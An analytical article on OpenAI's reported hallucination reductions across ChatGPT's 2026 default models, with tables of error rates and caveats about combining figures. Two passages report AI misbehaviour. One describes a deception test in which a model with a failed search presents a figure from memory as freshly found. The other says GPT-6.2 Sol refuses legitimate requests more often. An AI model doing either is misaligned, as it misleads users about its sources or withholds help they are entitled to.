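| Prompt set | Luna compared with GPT-5.5 Instant | Sol compared with GPT-5.5 Instant |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality-heavy | Roughly 30% fewer errors | Roughly 60% fewer errors |
| User-flagged | Roughly 30% fewer errors | Roughly 60% fewer errors |
| High-stakes | Over 60% fewer errors | Roughly 60% fewer errors |

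Luna's reduction on difficult medical, legal and financial prompts was about twice its reduction on the more typical, factuality-heavy set. OpenAI gave no percentage for the factuality-heavy set in May, so GPT-5.5 Instant may have had a similar gap between the two sets, though Sol improved about equally on all three sets it was tested on.

The gap also affects what free users get. Suppose GPT-5.5 Instant got 5% of its claims wrong on ordinary factual questions. Luna would get about 3.5% wrong and Sol about 2%. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one false claim in a 20-claim answer would fall from 64% with GPT-5.5 Instant to 51% with Luna and 33% with Sol. Luna and Sol would be much closer on high-stakes questions.

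The Decoder summed up the August change as more chats for free users but a weaker model. Luna is weaker than Sol, but on OpenAI's tests it made fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant, which free users had before. Free users also got unlimited text chats, so they should be less likely to be switched to a fallback model mid-conversation.

In its launch announcement, OpenAI reported a 68% reduction for Sol in answers containing at least one error. Luna's reduction was about 62%. OpenAI attributed Sol's improvement to better use of the sources it finds, especially for questions that depend on dates, numbers or rules.

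Shorter answers probably contributed a little to the 68% reduction. On the main HealthBench test, Sol's answers were about a fifth shorter than GPT-5.5 Instant's. If an answer shrinks from 20 claims to 16 and each claim still has a 4.75% chance of being false, the chance of at least one error falls from 62% to 54%. That is a relative reduction of 13%, so length alone can't explain the full drop.

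In an example from the announcement, a user asks whether they can cycle to a San Francisco beach after work without getting soaked. GPT-5.5 Instant's first reply covers rain, wind, temperature and mist, and mentions an official warning about high surf and rip currents. Sol's mentions only the lack of rain and the headwind. OpenAI preferred Sol's answer, which is reasonable for a cyclist, but anyone planning to swim would have needed the warning.

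The August card is clearer than the May one about reasoning effort. OpenAI ran "all safety evaluations" at the lowest reasoning setting each model uses in ChatGPT, to reflect the vast majority of use. If that includes the hallucination tests, the reductions apply to quick answers. Like the May card, the August card gives the absolute error rates only in a chart.

### Multiplying the reductions

If the May and August figures can be combined, false claims on high-stakes prompts fell by 81% between GPT-5.3 Instant in March and Sol in August. With GPT-5.3 Instant's error rate set at 100, a 52.5% reduction puts GPT-5.5 Instant at 47.5, and a further 60% reduction puts Sol at 19. Including the 26.8% reduction that OpenAI reported in March, with web access, would bring the total reduction since GPT-5.2 Instant to 86%.

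Small changes in the assumptions move the result a good deal:

| Assumption | Sol's rate if GPT-5.3 Instant's is 100 |
|---|---|
| Sol made 60% fewer errors than the original GPT-5.5 Instant | 19 |
| "Roughly 60%" was really 55% | 21 |
| "Roughly 60%" was really 65% | 17 |
| The baseline was the June update, with an error rate 25% below the original's | 14 |
| The baseline was the June update, with an error rate 25% above the original's | 24 |

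The chain also assumes that OpenAI used the same test both times. The two cards describe the high-stakes set in the same way, but OpenAI could have changed some of the prompts between them. If it had replaced easy questions with harder ones, Sol's 60% would apply to questions on which OpenAI had never measured the 52.5%. Similarly, if a new grader flagged slightly wrong doses that the old one had missed, GPT-5.5 Instant's measured error rate would rise without any change in the model, and 47.5 would no longer be the right starting point for August.

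OpenAI warns in the August card that scores from earlier system cards generally aren't directly comparable, because "policies, graders, datasets, evaluations, and other measurement details evolve over time". The warning is in the section on disallowed content, but hallucination scores depend just as much on graders and datasets. The GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 cards report different error rates for the same model, so something other than the model had apparently changed between them.

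The reductions can also be measured in different units. The 52.5% reduction is most likely for individual claims, while the 68% reduction is for whole answers, so combining them gives 15, which is neither a claim-level nor a response-level rate.

The absolute error rate for GPT-5.6 Sol on OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra probably isn't comparable with the chain. The page first listed the rate as 12.2% and later as 9.4%. If 9.4% were the 19 in the chain, GPT-5.3 Instant would have had an error rate of about 49%, and 12.2% would make it 64%. It is hard to believe that ChatGPT's default model in March got half of its claims wrong, even on difficult prompts. The launch page's figures probably come from a different test or count answers instead of claims. They may also be for a different version of Sol, since the August version was only for ordinary chats.

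Running every model on the same prompts with the same grader would be more reliable. OpenAI did this for disallowed content in August, in tables covering models from GPT-5.3 Instant to the new ones. In its text on hallucinations, it compared Sol and Luna only with GPT-5.5 Instant.

### GPT-6 in October

OpenAI changed ChatGPT's default models again two months later. On 7 October it started moving Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise users to GPT-6 Sol in the Chat tab, and the next day it started moving Free and Go users to GPT-6 Luna. The reductions for GPT-5.6 Luna therefore apply to a model that free users had for about two months.

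OpenAI had already released models called GPT-6 Sol and Luna in September, for longer tasks and programming in ChatGPT Work and Codex. *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* lists factuality among the strengths the two models share with GPT-6 Astra. The release notes describe them as separate from the models in Chat, so a test of "GPT-6 Sol" may not apply to the model that answers prescription questions in Chat.

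The system card for the October models, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), has separate sections on hallucinations and "Performance in Cases Flagged by Users". In August, OpenAI covered flagged conversations in the hallucination section. The new card's tests for deceptive behavior include a section called "Broken Search Tool". Such a test matters for factual answers because a model whose search fails may present a figure from memory as if it had just looked it up.

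Fortune reported in September that Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two researchers at Stanford, thought the GPT-6 Astra card did not always properly explain the evaluations, including the internal hallucination benchmark. According to a disclaimer on the launch page, scores were "the maximum at any effort". A hallucination rate reported that way could be lower than the rate for quick answers.

GPT-6 also answers in new ways that make false claims harder to count. It can start answering while it is still searching, and add findings later. If the first paragraph gives last year's tax threshold and a later one corrects it, a reader who stops early will have the wrong number. GPT-6 can also build a calculator inside the conversation. A tax calculator with an outdated rate would give a wrong result for every income the user entered, but a grader might count it as a single false claim.

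More answers now also depend on private information. In July OpenAI began letting US users connect their health records to ChatGPT, and in October it extended a similar feature for bank and investment accounts to US users on the Free and Go plans. A grader with web access can look up this year's pension contribution limit, but it needs a user's records to check how much they have already paid in.

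### GPT-6.2 in November and the defaults in December

The latest change was for paying users only. On 23 November OpenAI began rolling out a version of GPT-6.2 Sol tuned for the Chat tab, with improvements in image understanding, following instructions and web research (Levytam, 2026, *OpenAI Brings GPT-6.2 to ChatGPT's Main Chat Tab*). Free and Go users don't have it yet, and OpenAI has given no date (Schock, 2026, *GPT-6.2 in ChatGPT*).

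| Start of rollout | Free and Go | Plus and Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 5 May | GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant |
| 6 August | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| 7–8 October | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6 Sol |
| 23 November | GPT-6 Luna (no change) | GPT-6.2 Sol, tuned for Chat |

According to Schock's summary of OpenAI's system card, the new Chat model hallucinated much less often than GPT-6 Sol on prompts that users had flagged for factual errors. The two models had about the same error rate on other factual questions and on difficult medical, legal and financial ones. Subscribers who ask ChatGPT about drugs or taxes therefore have little reason to expect more accurate answers from this update.

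Results on the high-stakes set improved the most in May but did not improve in November. The only gain in November was on the user-flagged set, where new models have a built-in advantage. The August results had suggested that this advantage was small, but it could explain a good part of the November gain, particularly if OpenAI has added conversations in which GPT-6 Sol failed. OpenAI may also have trained the new model to avoid the kinds of error that users report, which would be a real improvement for people who ask similar questions.

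The new model also refuses legitimate requests slightly more often, according to Schock. If some of those refusals were responses to flagged prompts, they would have reduced the number of false claims without making the remaining answers more accurate.

The general and Chat versions of GPT-6.2 Sol can also be confused because they share a name. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which came out on 17 November, six days before the Chat version, covers GPT-6.2 Astra and the general version of GPT-6.2 Sol. Artificial Analysis' 55% hallucination rate is also for the general version, so neither source covers the quick answers that subscribers now get in the Chat tab.
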